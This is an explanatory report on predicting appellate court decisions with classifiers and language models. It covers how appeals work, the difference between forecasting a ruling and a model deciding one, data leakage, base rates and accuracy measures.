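# Predicting appellate court decisions with machine learning: accuracy measures and what disagreement with judges does and does not show

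## What an appeal decides, and three different tasks for a model

Researchers in law, political science and computer science use computers to predict court decisions. They give a model a description of a case and compare its output with what the judges did. Scholars were already looking for numerical patterns in judges' votes in the 1940s (Stiglitz, *The Predictable Court*, 2026). Research in law and political science has focused mostly on the US Supreme Court, and computer scientists have since added the European Court of Human Rights and courts in China, France, India, Brazil and elsewhere. More recently, researchers have asked language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT, how a case ought to come out, and then checked whether the judges agreed. Much of the research of both kinds concerns appeals.

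### How an appeal works

In an appeal, the side that lost in one court (the appellant) asks a higher court to correct the result. In the US federal system, the appeal court works from the record, which is the evidence, filings and rulings that the trial court or agency already has. It takes no new evidence and hears no witnesses, according to the guide for journalists from U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. The parties add written legal arguments called briefs. The appellant must show that the court below made a legal error that affected the decision. The other side, the appellee, can answer that the decision was right or that any mistake was too small to change the outcome, according to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*. Judges decide more than 80 percent of federal appeals on the briefs, without oral argument. Appeals therefore look well suited to a text model, since nearly everything the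 judges consider is written before they rule, although outsiders often cannot get all of it.

The standard of review sets how much deference appeal judges owe the decision below. They may generally overturn a finding of fact only if it was "clearly erroneous". They usually consider questions of law afresh. They overturn discretionary decisions, such as many rulings on evidence, only if the trial judge abused that discretion. So three appeal judges might all suspect that the trial judge believed the wrong witness, and still be right to leave the decision alone. A model that decides the whole dispute from scratch, without applying the standard of review, is performing a different task from the appeal court's.

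An appeals court can affirm the lower court's decision, which leaves it standing, or reverse it, which overturns it. It can also vacate the decision, which cancels it without putting the opposite result in its place, and it can remand the case, which sends it back for further proceedings. A court may affirm on one claim, vacate on another and remand the rest, which lawyers call a mixed result. Researchers often reduce these outcomes to two categories, which can lose information. Stiglitz, following earlier studies, codes every Supreme Court vote as "affirm" or "reverse". The lawyer Adam Unikowsky, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024), noted that in *DeVillier v. Texas* the Supreme Court sent the case back on a narrow ground without deciding the question it had agreed to hear. A model's answer to that question therefore could not be checked against a ruling from the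 Court.

Three randomly selected judges normally hear a federal appeal, and two of them are enough to decide it. A judge who disagrees can publish a dissent. Occasionally the full court rehears a case, which is called sitting en banc. State supreme courts generally have more than five justices and the US Supreme Court has nine, according to Justia's *Appeals of Judgments in Lawsuits*. A model can therefore try to predict the result of the case or the vote of each judge, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In a case that splits five to four, a model can get eight of the nine votes right and still name the wrong winner. Judges can also influence each other's votes. Stiglitz points out that a justice who leans towards affirming may reconsider on learning that an ally wants to reverse.

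Judges must also consider precedent, the earlier decisions on similar questions. Some precedent is binding, such as Supreme Court decisions, which a federal panel must follow. Other precedent is only persuasive. Judges may depart from it, but they tend to give it weight for consistency and because another court has already thought the problem through. Each new opinion can also become precedent. A textbook on OpenWA Pressbooks accordingly gives appeal courts two functions, correcting errors and making law.

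The balance between those functions shifts towards lawmaking at the Supreme Court. The losing party in a federal trial normally has a right to appeal, and the courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year. The Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100 and chooses nearly all of them itself. Its rule for choosing cases, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 10*, requires "compelling reasons". The first example is a conflict between two courts of appeals on the same important matter, which means competent judges have already reached opposite conclusions. The justices are also less likely to take a case if they think the lower court got it right, which is why they reverse more often than they affirm. Stiglitz describes the Court as in a meaningful sense "creating rather than following law", so that knowing the law gives only a partial idea of how the justices will vote.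 These differences are a good reason not to assume that a result about the Supreme Court applies to ordinary appeals.

### Trained classifiers and general language models

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of labels, such as "affirm" and "reverse". Researchers train it on descriptions of decided cases with the correct labels, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit those labels reasonably well. Given a new case, it returns a label or a probability. The description can be a few facts about the case or the text of a document. In a contest with legal experts over the Supreme Court's 2002 term, Theodore Ruger and colleagues used six features per case, including the court it came from, the area of law and the type of party on each side. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, trained classifiers on texts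 from the European Court of Human Rights and described the output of such systems as "pattern-based guesses" from the words in a case. A classifier learns which descriptions went with which results in one court, and it can do this without following a legal argument.

Developers train a general language model on an enormous range of text and then to follow instructions, without singling out one court's rulings. The user supplies the materials and a request, and the model writes an answer, with reasons if the user wants them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the agreed facts of a simulated war-crimes appeal, both sides' briefs, the statute, a precedent and the trial judgment. They summarized the precedent and the trial judgment because the trial judgments alone ran to about 229,000 tokens, or word fragments, and the model could take in only 128,000. They asked it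 to affirm or reverse and to explain its decision in a short paragraph.

The two kinds of model overlap, because a language model can be trained to work as a classifier. Stiglitz further trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, on Supreme Court cases from 2010 onwards so that it returns the probability that a given justice will vote to reverse.

The prompt determines whether a language model is predicting a decision or making one, even when the model and the facts are the same. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) used four general language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to forecast every argued case of the Supreme Court's October 2025 term. One of the prompts in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) also asks for a prediction, beginning "You are helping predict a U.S. Supreme Court justice's answer". Posner and Saran instead asked GPT-4o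 to act as the judge, with a prompt that began "You are an appeals judge in a pending case".

### Forecasting, deciding and recovering an outcome

A forecast is a prediction of what a particular court will do, based only on what was known before the ruling. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) followed rules that fit this definition, though they studied lawsuits in trial courts rather than appeals. For each forecast, they used only what was on the record at that point in the case. They excluded the document that recorded the result and everything filed on or after its date, and they drew comparisons only from cases that had ended before the new one began. In an appeal, the cut-off might be the last brief or, as in Stiglitz's study, the end of oral argument.

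Within that limit, a forecaster can use any information that improves the prediction. Stiglitz reports that his model learned that Justice Thomas tends to vote to reverse when Justice Sotomayor is critical of the respondent (the side defending the decision below) at oral argument. This pattern helps predict his vote, though it would be absurd for a judge to cite it as a reason for a decision.

A model decision is the model's own answer to how the appeal should come out under the law. It should depend on the statute, the precedents, the record and the standard of review, not on the judges' habits. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues wrote in a footnote that predicting judgments is "a very different task from actual decision-making", and they opposed using their models to make decisions.

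Outcome recovery means working out the result of a case from text that judges wrote with or after the decision. In its simplest form, this means reading the full judgment and recording the result. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studies the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears workplace disputes at first instance. Its instructions require labellers to identify the result of each claim from the full judgment, going by substance rather than wording. For example, if the tribunal "dismissed" a claim after a full hearing because it had no merit, the correct label is that the claim failed on the merits. Outcome recovery is useful because anyone studying thousands of cases needs a reliable list of how they ended.

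Recovery is harder to recognise when researchers cut out the ruling and give the model only the judge's account of the facts. A judge who already knows the result may describe the facts to suit it. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), on the same tribunal, calls its task "case outcome prediction", although it uses the judges' own summaries of the facts and claims, and it acknowledges a debate about the label.

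In *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that set out to predict court decisions and found only 12, about 7 percent, with data suitable for predicting anything in advance. Part of the explanation is that "prediction" in machine learning means assigning a label, whether or not the event has happened yet, while lawyers take it to be about the future. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022), an earlier paper by Medvedeva and other colleagues, proposed separate names for three tasks: outcome identification for finding the verdict in a judgment, outcome-based judgement categorisation for sorting judgments by result from the rest of their text, and outcome forecasting for predicting decisions in advance. Outcome recovery covers the first two. None of these names covers a model that decides the appeal itself.

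A hypothetical appeal shows how far forecasting a decision can diverge from making one. A tenant breaks a wrist on an icy shared staircase and sues the landlord. In 1974 the state's supreme court held that landlords have no duty to clear natural ice, and it has never overruled that decision. The trial judge dismisses the claim, and the state's court of appeals affirms because the 1974 decision binds it. At this level, a forecaster and a conscientious judge would both have said "affirm".

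The state supreme court then agrees to hear the case, to decide only whether the 1974 rule should survive. Four of its seven justices have criticised the rule in earlier opinions. Someone gives a language model the briefs and those opinions and asks what the court will do. A sensible reply is "Reverse, with a probability of 80 percent." In a new session, the same person supplies the same materials and asks how the court should decide the appeal under current law. The model replies "affirm", because the precedent is on point, landlords have arranged their leases and insurance around it for fifty years, and the tenant argues only that a different rule would be better policy. Both replies can be correct, just as a lawyer can coherently tell a client that the court will reverse even though precedent supports affirming.

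Georgia's supreme court lists this situation among its grounds for taking a case, in *Rule 40. Standard for Granting*: the lower court "faithfully applies" a precedent, but the precedent "warrants reconsideration". A supreme court may abandon its own precedent, so "reverse" could be a lawful answer too, though theories of law differ on how free the justices are to do so. The model's answer depended heavily on the words "as it stands" in the request. If the person had asked how the justices should use their power to overrule, the model might have defended "reverse" just as well.

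Suppose the court does reverse, five votes to two. The forecast was right. If the justices had affirmed instead, the forecast would have been a miss, and the miss would have belonged to the forecaster, because a court cannot be mistaken about what it did. (One miss would say little about the forecaster's skill, since events with a probability of 80 percent fail to happen one time in five.)

Another task is to give a model the finished opinion and ask for the result. If it wrongly answers "affirmed", perhaps because the opinion mentions that the court of appeals had affirmed, it has misread the text, and anyone can confirm the error by checking the last page. The exception is a judgment that is itself unclear, and the instructions in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* let the labeller record that the outcome cannot be determined.

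The model's decision, "affirm", also failed to match the court's, but the reason is not obvious. The model may have got the law wrong, or the court may have. They may have been answering different questions, as they arguably were in the icy staircase case, or the law may have allowed both answers. Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the 31 US federal judges who had decided the same simulated appeal, and asked whether that made it a better or worse judge. Unikowsky, who had Claude 3 Opus decide Supreme Court cases from the briefs, put "wrong" in quotation marks for decisions that differed from the Court's, and wrote that he often found the model's analysis more persuasive. One lawyer's opinion does not show that the Court erred. The quotation marks were still appropriate, because scoring a model's decisions by how often they match the court's, and calling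 the result accuracy, treats them as forecasts, which the model was not asked to make.

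## Setting up the test: outcomes, inputs and leaks

### Coding the outcome

To compare a model with a court, researchers must first record what the court did, which can be harder than it sounds. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions* (2026) describes a small experiment on *Chatrie v. United States*, a Supreme Court case that began with a bank robbery. Police had used a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over data on phones near the bank around the time of the crime. Okello Chatrie wanted the evidence that led to him excluded, but the lower courts had refused. While the case was pending, the experimenters gave the case papers to three commercial legal AI platforms (CoCounsel, Harvey and LexisNexis Protégé). All three predicted that the justices would reverse.

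In its formal order in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the lower court's decision and remanded the case. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. The majority left the court of appeals to decide whether the search was reasonable. It also declined to address the good-faith exception, under which courts admit evidence that police gathered while honestly relying on a defective warrant.

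All three platforms were right if the outcome is coded as whether the party who appealed got the decision below set aside, but wrong if "vacate and remand" is its own category. Each platform correctly predicted the votes of eight of the nine justices. Two wrongly placed Justice Kavanaugh in dissent, and the third wrongly placed Justice Barrett in the majority. The experimenters thought the forecasts pointed to a ruling that would require more judicial supervision of how police narrow the list of phones, but the majority left that question open. Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing, since NC Criminal Law expects the lower courts to apply the good-faith exception. A client who had asked only whether the evidence would be thrown out could have been badly misled by a forecast that most researchers would score as correct.

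Some of this was foreseeable, because the U.S. Supreme Court had agreed to decide only whether the police violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. A researcher can write a coding rule for narrow remands before the ruling comes out. Writing it afterwards is risky, because the choice of rule can determine whether the prediction counts as correct.

Split results raise the same problem on a larger scale. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, used an open-weight language model to label about 440,000 published opinions of the US Courts of Appeals from 1892 to 2025. They checked the labels against the Songer database, a sample of about 23,000 hand-coded opinions. The court had affirmed in part in about 9 percent of the hand-coded cases, and how researchers count those cases changes the apparent success rate of appeals. Excluding the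 few cases with no decision on the merits, appellants won 29 percent of the Songer cases if split results count as losses, 32 percent if they are dropped, and 38 percent if they count as wins. Studies count split results differently. Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, studied the Supreme Court of India and counted an appeal as successful if the court accepted any part of it. Manathunga and Doan (2026), in *Predicting Workers’ Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, relied on an analyst who recorded a win when the injured worker got most of what they had asked for, and acknowledged that some of these calls were subjective.

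Labels also contain plain mistakes. In Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec's study, the model matched the human coders' exact disposition in 87.0 percent of cases and matched them on which side had won in 92.9 percent. It matched 97 percent of simple affirmances but only 35 percent of the cases that the coders had marked "affirmed in part and reversed in part" with no remand, where its most common error was to add a remand. When the researchers reran the model through other computing providers, individual labels such as the disposition matched exactly across runs only 80 to 85 percent of the time, although overall accuracy changed by no more than 2 or 3 points.

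Not every mismatch is a machine error. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec also compared both sets of labels with the federal courts' administrative records. The machine's dispositions agreed with the records 88.9 percent of the time and the human coders' 88.3 percent, though the human figure is based on far fewer cases. The records are also incomplete, omitting about 13,000 dissents that the researchers found. They concluded that many of the machine's "errors" were reasonable differences of opinion. However, in a sample of 250 cases, human coders agreed with one another on the disposition somewhat more closely than the machine agreed with them (0.93 against 0.88, on an agreement measure whose maximum is 1).

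A little arithmetic shows why errors of this size matter. Take a two-way test in which 7 percent of the labels are wrong, and assume that those errors have nothing to do with the model's own. A forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time will match the label in

0.80 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.07 = 0.758,

or about 76 percent of cases. (The second term is the cases in which two mistakes cancel out.) A perfect forecaster would score 93.

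The effect on the disagreement rate is proportionally larger. If a model and a court really differ in 10 percent of cases, the faulty labels will make them appear to differ in

0.10 × 0.93 + 0.90 × 0.07 = 0.156,

or nearly 16 percent. Two in five of those apparent disagreements would be clerical errors. Anyone who wants to know whether the model or the court was mistaken should therefore start by rereading what the court ordered. It's worth rereading some of the agreements too, because a wrong label can also hide a real disagreement.

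The assumption of unrelated errors can fail, particularly if the same language model both labels the outcomes and makes the forecasts. If it makes the same mistakes on complicated cases at both stages, its score will be too high. Manathunga and Doan looked for label errors by comparing the analyst's labels with the majority vote of eight language models. The two differed in 2,024 of 14,225 cases, about 14 percent. In the few mismatches the researchers checked, the analyst seemed to be right.

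### Choosing inputs that existed before the ruling

A fair forecast of an appeal can use the lower court's decision from the start, the briefs once the parties have filed them, and the transcript once the judges have heard argument. Each stage adds information, so an accuracy score means little unless the researcher says at which stage the forecast was made. Briefs are a natural choice because both sides write them before anyone knows the result. *Does Lawyering Matter* (Tippett, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) used briefs to predict rulings on summary judgment, in which a trial judge decides a case without a full trial. But briefs can be hard to collect in bulk, and courts publish their judgments in large, free, well-organised databases, so for years most researchers used the judgments instead.

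Even a neutral-looking summary can leak information about the outcome. The US Supreme Court releases each opinion with a syllabus, a summary by a court official called the Reporter of Decisions. The *Chatrie* syllabus opens with several paragraphs of background that someone could easily paste into a prompt. They mention that Google logged a phone's location about every two minutes. A page or two later, the same detail appears among the Court's reasons for finding that the police had conducted a search. The briefs may well have stressed it too, but whoever wrote the background knew which facts had mattered to the Court.

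The best-known example of this problem comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states from people who have already tried their national courts. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) collected 584 cases on the rights to freedom from torture, a fair trial, and private and family life. They chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would score 50 percent. They removed the section announcing the result from each judgment, counted the most frequent words and short phrases in the remaining sections, and grouped related phrases into topics. They then trained a classifier to separate violations from non-violations, and it was right 79 percent of the time on average.

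The facts section was the best predictor. Aletras and colleagues took this as consistent with legal realism, here the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case. But the Court writes the facts section itself, in the same document as its decision. If judges who have found a violation describe the applicant's treatment in more detail, a classifier can use that detail to predict the outcome, and its accuracy would then reflect how judges write much more than how they decide.

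Aletras and colleagues had no access to the original applications and briefs, so they used the judgments as a "(crude) proxy" and acknowledged that the Court might have tailored its account of the facts to the outcome. They gave three reasons to think any such bias was limited. The Court usually takes its facts from national courts, which have already rejected the complaint. It has to appear impartial, so it is unlikely to leave out something crucial. And the parties seldom dispute the facts as the Court states them, only their legal significance. These are fair reasons to doubt outright distortion, but both parties can accept every sentence of a summary whose length and choice of detail still reveal the outcome. This leaves the conditional claim that Aletras and colleagues made themselves, that the method should also work on applications and briefs if they resemble the judgments closely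 enough.

Later work on the same court suggested a lower figure. In *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2020), Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling also worked from published judgments, and their accuracy averaged 75 percent across nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. When they trained only on earlier cases and tested on later ones, as real forecasting requires, average accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 percent. (Daniel Katz and colleagues tested their model of the US Supreme Court in a similar way, year by year.) A classifier given only the judges' surnames reached 65 percent. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues replaced the judgments with summaries that the Court itself writes before it rules and publishes when it notifies a government of a complaint.

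That last step was still rare in 2023, as the review by Medvedeva and McBride showed. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) added in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that accuracy was much lower in the few papers that made true forecasts. The gap is consistent with judge-written text having inflated accuracy in the other papers, but the courts and case mixes also differ, so it does not measure the size of the leak. The figures from this period come from word counts and small classifiers, so they are not an upper limit on how accurately a current language model could predict outcomes from a full set of briefs.

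Some attempts to fix the problem have fixed only part of it. Nigam and colleagues wanted to simulate the moment a case comes before the Supreme Court of India, with "only the information available at that time". They gave several models the facts alone, then added statutes and precedents, then the lower court's ruling, then the lawyers' arguments. The F1 score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the strongest of these models, rose from 0.695 with the facts alone to 0.737 with all the inputs. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Most of the gain came from the lower court's ruling and the arguments, and adding the statutes and precedents made almost no difference.

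But all of these inputs came from the finished judgments. A program sorted the sentences of each judgment by their role and passed on the relevant ones. The precedents were therefore those the judges had chosen to mention, and the arguments were the judges' summaries of what the lawyers had argued. An advocate preparing for the hearing would have had neither. The study shows that a model does better with a fuller account of a case, but not how well it would have done with only the information available at the time of the hearing.

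Manathunga and Doan came closer to measuring the difference. They used cases from the North Carolina Industrial Commission, which settles disputes over workplace injuries and is an administrative board, not an appeal court. Its decisions list the issues for the hearing and later set out findings of fact. The researchers gave eight language models, including GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3, one section or the other. The models averaged 51 percent accuracy from the issues alone and 84 percent from the findings. Always predicting that the worker wins would have scored about 63 to 65 percent, which is better than the models' average from the issues.

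That jump of 33 points probably has two causes. The findings contain far more information, such as medical evidence and testimony, and they include the commission's conclusions about that evidence. One finding reproduced in the study records a doctor's opinion that growths on a worker's hands had nothing to do with the accident, and adds that the doctor confirmed it under questioning. If the dispute is about those growths, the finding leaves little to decide. Manathunga and Doan assumed that the findings "exist beforehand", but accepted that a reader may be able to sense from them where the decision is heading. The two tests also used different sets of cases, because only 6,103 files had a list of issues, while 14,225 had findings. A cleaner experiment would compare the commission's findings with the parties' own filings in the same disputes.

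Hindsight can also enter through the choice of cases. In 2015, the European Court of Human Rights delivered 891 judgments on the merits and turned away or struck out more than 80,000 applications. Its database does not report those applications. In the United States, Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec matched about 285,000 published opinions to administrative records covering about 2.4 million federal appeals since 1971, or roughly one in eight. They note that dissents are far more common in published cases, and that a dissent may itself be a reason to publish. A forecaster with a new appeal doesn't know whether it will end in a published opinion. Accuracy on published cases therefore measures performance on a group that judges selected partly by how the cases turned out.

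### What a language model may already know

A researcher can control everything that goes into a classifier, but a general language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, which may include the answer. Supreme Court rulings are an obvious risk, because newspapers, law firms and bloggers all report them. If a model is given only the briefs from a famous case ten years ago and asked how the Court should decide it, the model may still reproduce the actual result from its training data. It may also produce a fluent legal argument for that result without mentioning where the result came from. Kapoor and colleagues note more generally that, with so much training data, it is hard to tell whether a model can handle similar questions or only the ones it was trained on.

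The simplest protection is to test a model on rulings made after its training cutoff, the date after which the developer added no more text, because the model can't have learned those rulings in training. This is hard in practice. Manathunga and Doan tried to assemble a set of disputes from after their models' release but failed, mainly because developers kept updating the models. The published cutoffs for the models they list ran from September 2021 to August 2024, and their cases dated from 1990 to 2024, so most of the cases were old enough to have been in the models' training data.

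The researchers also replaced names, dates and similar details with placeholders, then asked two of the models to identify each case by its number, year and parties. Neither could, and the researchers concluded that memory had contributed little to the results. That is plausible for obscure disputes before a state board. However, a model might connect a set of facts with a result without being able to name the parties, and the researchers extended their conclusion to six models they had not tested. The test would also work poorly for Supreme Court cases, because a case about a geofence warrant and a robbed credit union is easy to recognise even with every name removed.

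Removing names also discards useful information. Manathunga and Doan point out that a lawyer can't tell whether a precedent is binding without knowing which court decided it, so crude redaction removes part of the legal problem. It harms forecasting even more, because the judges' names are among the most useful facts a forecaster has. An invented case, like the one Posner and Saran used, needs no redaction because no real court has ruled on it, but for the same reason it can't show how well a model forecasts real rulings.

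A cutoff is useless if the model can search the web, because it may find the opinion itself or a law firm's summary of it. Many legal products are also connected to databases that constantly add new decisions. Telling the model not to look is weak protection. The *Chatrie* experimenters instructed each platform to rely only on the documents they had uploaded, but admitted they could not be certain that it had. Before a ruling, the model may instead find commentators' predictions online. A forecaster is entitled to use them, but a good score may then be partly due to the commentators.

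The most convincing way to guard against leaks is to publish the forecast before the court rules. The experimenters published theirs on June 17, 2026 for this reason, seven weeks after oral argument and twelve days before the decision. They gave each platform the petition asking the Court to take the case, a brief from each side, part of the record and the argument transcript, and they published the full prompt. A forecast published before the ruling can't rely on memory of the ruling or a search for it. Publishing early also prevents someone from trying twenty prompts after the ruling and reporting only the one that worked.

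One case is too few to measure the platforms' accuracy. The experimenters ran each platform once and stated that a correct answer would not establish reliability. "Reverse" was also the natural guess, because the Supreme Court reverses more often than it affirms. The prompt began "You are acting as the Justices of the Supreme Court", asked for a prediction of each justice's vote and then asked for a majority opinion, so it isn't entirely clear whether the platforms were predicting the Court's ruling or deciding the case themselves.

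Sealed tests also take a long time to gather enough cases. A forecaster who covers 60 Supreme Court cases in a year and gets 70 percent right has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Tests on old cases can include more cases but carry a greater risk of leaks, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test and see whether the results agree.

### How each leak shows in the results

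Most leaks produce signs that a reader can look for in a published study or ask the researchers to test for. Each sign can also have a harmless cause, so finding one is a reason to check further.

- Judge-written facts: accuracy drops sharply when the researchers replace text from the judgment with the parties' briefs in the same cases. Some of the drop may only mean that the briefs are longer and harder to use.
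- Leftover traces of the result: a classifier scores close to 100 percent, and the words it relies on most are ones like "remand" or "dismissed". Deleting those words brings the score down.
- Training on later cases: a random division of cases into training and test sets gives a higher score than a division by date.
- Memory: a language model does much better on cases from before its training cutoff than on later ones. The court may also have changed, so it helps to run a simple classifier on both periods and see whether it declines too. Another sign is that the model names the right result when it gets only the title of the case.
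- Web search: the score rises when search is on, and the log lists pages from after the ruling.
- Choosing a prompt after the fact: the reported prompt beats slight rewordings of itself on the old cases, and loses its advantage on new ones.
- Selection by outcome: accuracy falls when the researchers add unpublished decisions, or follow every appeal filed in a given month through to its end.

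## Choosing the measures: base rates, baselines and calibration

Even when a test has no data leakage, its score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the court reverses. Always predicting "affirm" would be right 90% of the time in a court that reverses one appeal in ten, but less than half the time at the US Supreme Court, which reverses most of the decisions it reviews.

### How often courts reverse

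In the year to September 30, 2025, the federal courts of appeals reversed 7.9 percent of the appeals they decided on the merits, according to U.S. Courts. The official table lowers this rate by counting appeals affirmed in part and reversed in part as affirmed. It lowers the rate further by including in the total dismissals and 2,226 prisoner cases that ended at the stage of a certificate of appealability, the permission some prisoners need before they can appeal. Among appeals that the courts either affirmed or reversed, the rate was 1,711 out of 16,342, or 10.5 percent. A researcher should use as the base rate whichever figure matches the cases the model is tested on.

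The reversal rate varies by court and type of case. The Eighth Circuit reversed 2.7 percent of its criminal appeals and the First Circuit 16.8 percent. The D.C. Circuit's overall rate was 36.1 percent because it reversed in 153 of its 176 criminal decisions. Those reversals probably came from a batch of linked appeals, since the court's rate in other appeals was about 12 percent. A table of past reversal rates by circuit and case type is therefore a better baseline than "always affirm", and a model given thousands of words of briefs should beat it.

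The Supreme Court sets aside a much larger share of the decisions it reviews than the courts of appeals do. *The Statistics* (2025), the *Harvard Law Review*'s annual tally, reports that the Court considered 4,021 petitions in its 2024 term and granted 68, or 1.7 percent. In 59 cases that it took from lower courts and decided with full opinions, it reversed 31, vacated 13 and affirmed 15, so it set aside the decision below about 75 percent of the time. The tally counts a partial reversal as a reversal, and the official table for the courts of appeals uses the opposite convention, but most of the gap between 8 and 75 percent comes from the justices' choice of cases.

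The same pattern appears in Texas, whose supreme court also chooses most of its cases. The court reversed in 75.8 percent of the cases it heard and decided in its 2025–2026 term, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*. Reversal rates also vary by court of origin. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)* puts the US Supreme Court's reversal rate for the Ninth Circuit at 79 percent.

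These rates can change over time. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* thought the justices found fault with the circuits less often in the 2025 term, probably because circuit judges had adjusted to the Court's conservative majority. If they are right, a baseline taken from earlier terms may be too high.

A dataset's base rate can also differ from that of the court it came from. U.S. Courts classifies 85.9 percent of the federal appeals courts' decisions as unpublished. Appellants succeed in 29 percent or more of the cases in the Songer database, but that rate covers only published opinions. Those opinions come from earlier decades, so publication may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a model tuned to them would predict far too many reversals in an ordinary year's appeals.

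### How settlement shapes the base rate

Judges rule only on disputes that the parties bring to court and don't settle. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that this selection pushes success rates towards 50 percent, at trial and on appeal, whatever the legal standard.

Suppose a plaintiff who lost at trial will collect $1 million if the appeal succeeds, and each side would spend $100,000 on it. If both sides put the chance of success at 20 percent, the appeal is worth $100,000 to the plaintiff after costs, while the defendant expects to lose $300,000 including costs. Any payment between those two sums leaves both better off, so they should settle. If the plaintiff instead thinks the chance is 60 percent, the plaintiff will want at least $500,000. The defendant still won't pay more than $300,000, so they fight. In general, they fight when

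(appellant's estimate − appellee's estimate) × amount at stake > the two sides' combined costs.

Lawyers are most likely to disagree widely about an appeal's chances when the case is close, since few will misjudge a hopeless appeal by 40 percentage points. Cases with an obvious winner settle, and those left for the judges are close to even. As Stiglitz notes, the prediction that each side will win 50 percent of these cases depends on conditions such as equal stakes and equal ability to predict the result.

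The reversal rate in federal appeals is far below 50 percent, and unequal stakes are one likely reason. Someone serving a long sentence has little to lose by appealing, and the government has little reason to offer a deal. Settlement should remove more appeals in private civil cases, where both sides can bargain over money. According to U.S. Courts, 43 percent of private civil appeals (excluding prisoners' petitions) ended without a ruling on the merits, compared with 24 percent of criminal appeals. These figures fit that expectation loosely, because they also include appeals dismissed for procedural failures. Even in private civil cases, reversals made up only 13 percent of the appeals that courts either affirmed or reversed.

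An observed success rate is also a poor test of the theory. Stiglitz points out that a 50 percent rate could come from equal numbers of certain winners and certain losers. He instead examined the probabilities his model gave Supreme Court cases before the rulings. Most were a little above 50 percent, and few cases looked like certain losers. He took this as broad support for Priest and Klein, after allowing for the justices' own selection of cases. But a model also gives middling probabilities when it can't separate strong cases from weak ones, so some of the uncertainty he measured may come from the model. Better-informed lawyers might have found those cases easier to predict.

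A base rate describes only the appeals that reached a decision, so it will change if the parties' behaviour changes. If cheap forecasts persuaded more people to drop hopeless appeals, the remaining ones would be harder to predict, and a model's accuracy could fall even though the model stayed the same.

### Scoring yes-or-no predictions

Take 1,000 appeals, of which the court affirms 900 and reverses 100. A model reads them and flags 150 as likely reversals. The results fall into four groups:

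- a = 60 reversals that the model flagged
- b = 90 affirmances that it flagged by mistake
- c = 40 reversals that it missed
- d = 810 affirmances that it correctly left alone

The table compares this model with the rule "always affirm", where n is the total number of appeals.

| Measure | Formula | Always affirm | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (a + d) / n | 90% | 87% |
| Precision on reversals | a / (a + b) | undefined | 40% |
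| Recall on reversals | a / (a + c) | 0% | 60% |
| F1 on reversals | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0 | 0.48 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [a / (a + c) + d / (b + d)] | 50% | 75% |
| Matthews correlation | (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)] | undefined, usually set to 0 | 0.42 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0 | 0.41 |

The model is less accurate than the simple rule "always affirm", but it can help a law firm choose which appeals to study. The rule can't, because it predicts the same outcome for every appeal. Suppose a firm has time to study 150 of the 1,000 files closely. If it picks them at random, it can expect to find 15 of the coming reversals. If it picks the 150 that the model flagged, it will find 60. The model's other predictions are also informative, because the court reverses fewer than 5 percent of the appeals it didn't flag.

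Accuracy doesn't show this because it gives both kinds of mistake the same weight. Compared with "always affirm", the model catches 60 more reversals but raises 90 false alarms. Acting on its flags is therefore better than ignoring them only if missing a reversal is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. A missed reversal might lead a client to turn down a sensible settlement, while a false alarm might waste an afternoon's reading.

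Precision is the share of cases flagged as reversals that are in fact reversed, and recall is the share of reversals that the model flags. It is easy to raise either one by letting the other fall. A model that flags only the most obvious reversal can have perfect precision, and one that flags every case has perfect recall.

Precision also changes with the base rate. Suppose the same model is used on a court that reverses 75 percent of its cases, and it still identifies 60 percent of the reversals and wrongly flags 10 percent of the affirmances. Its precision rises from 40 to 95 percent, although the model has not improved. Its accuracy falls to about 68 percent, below the 75 percent it would get by always predicting reversal.

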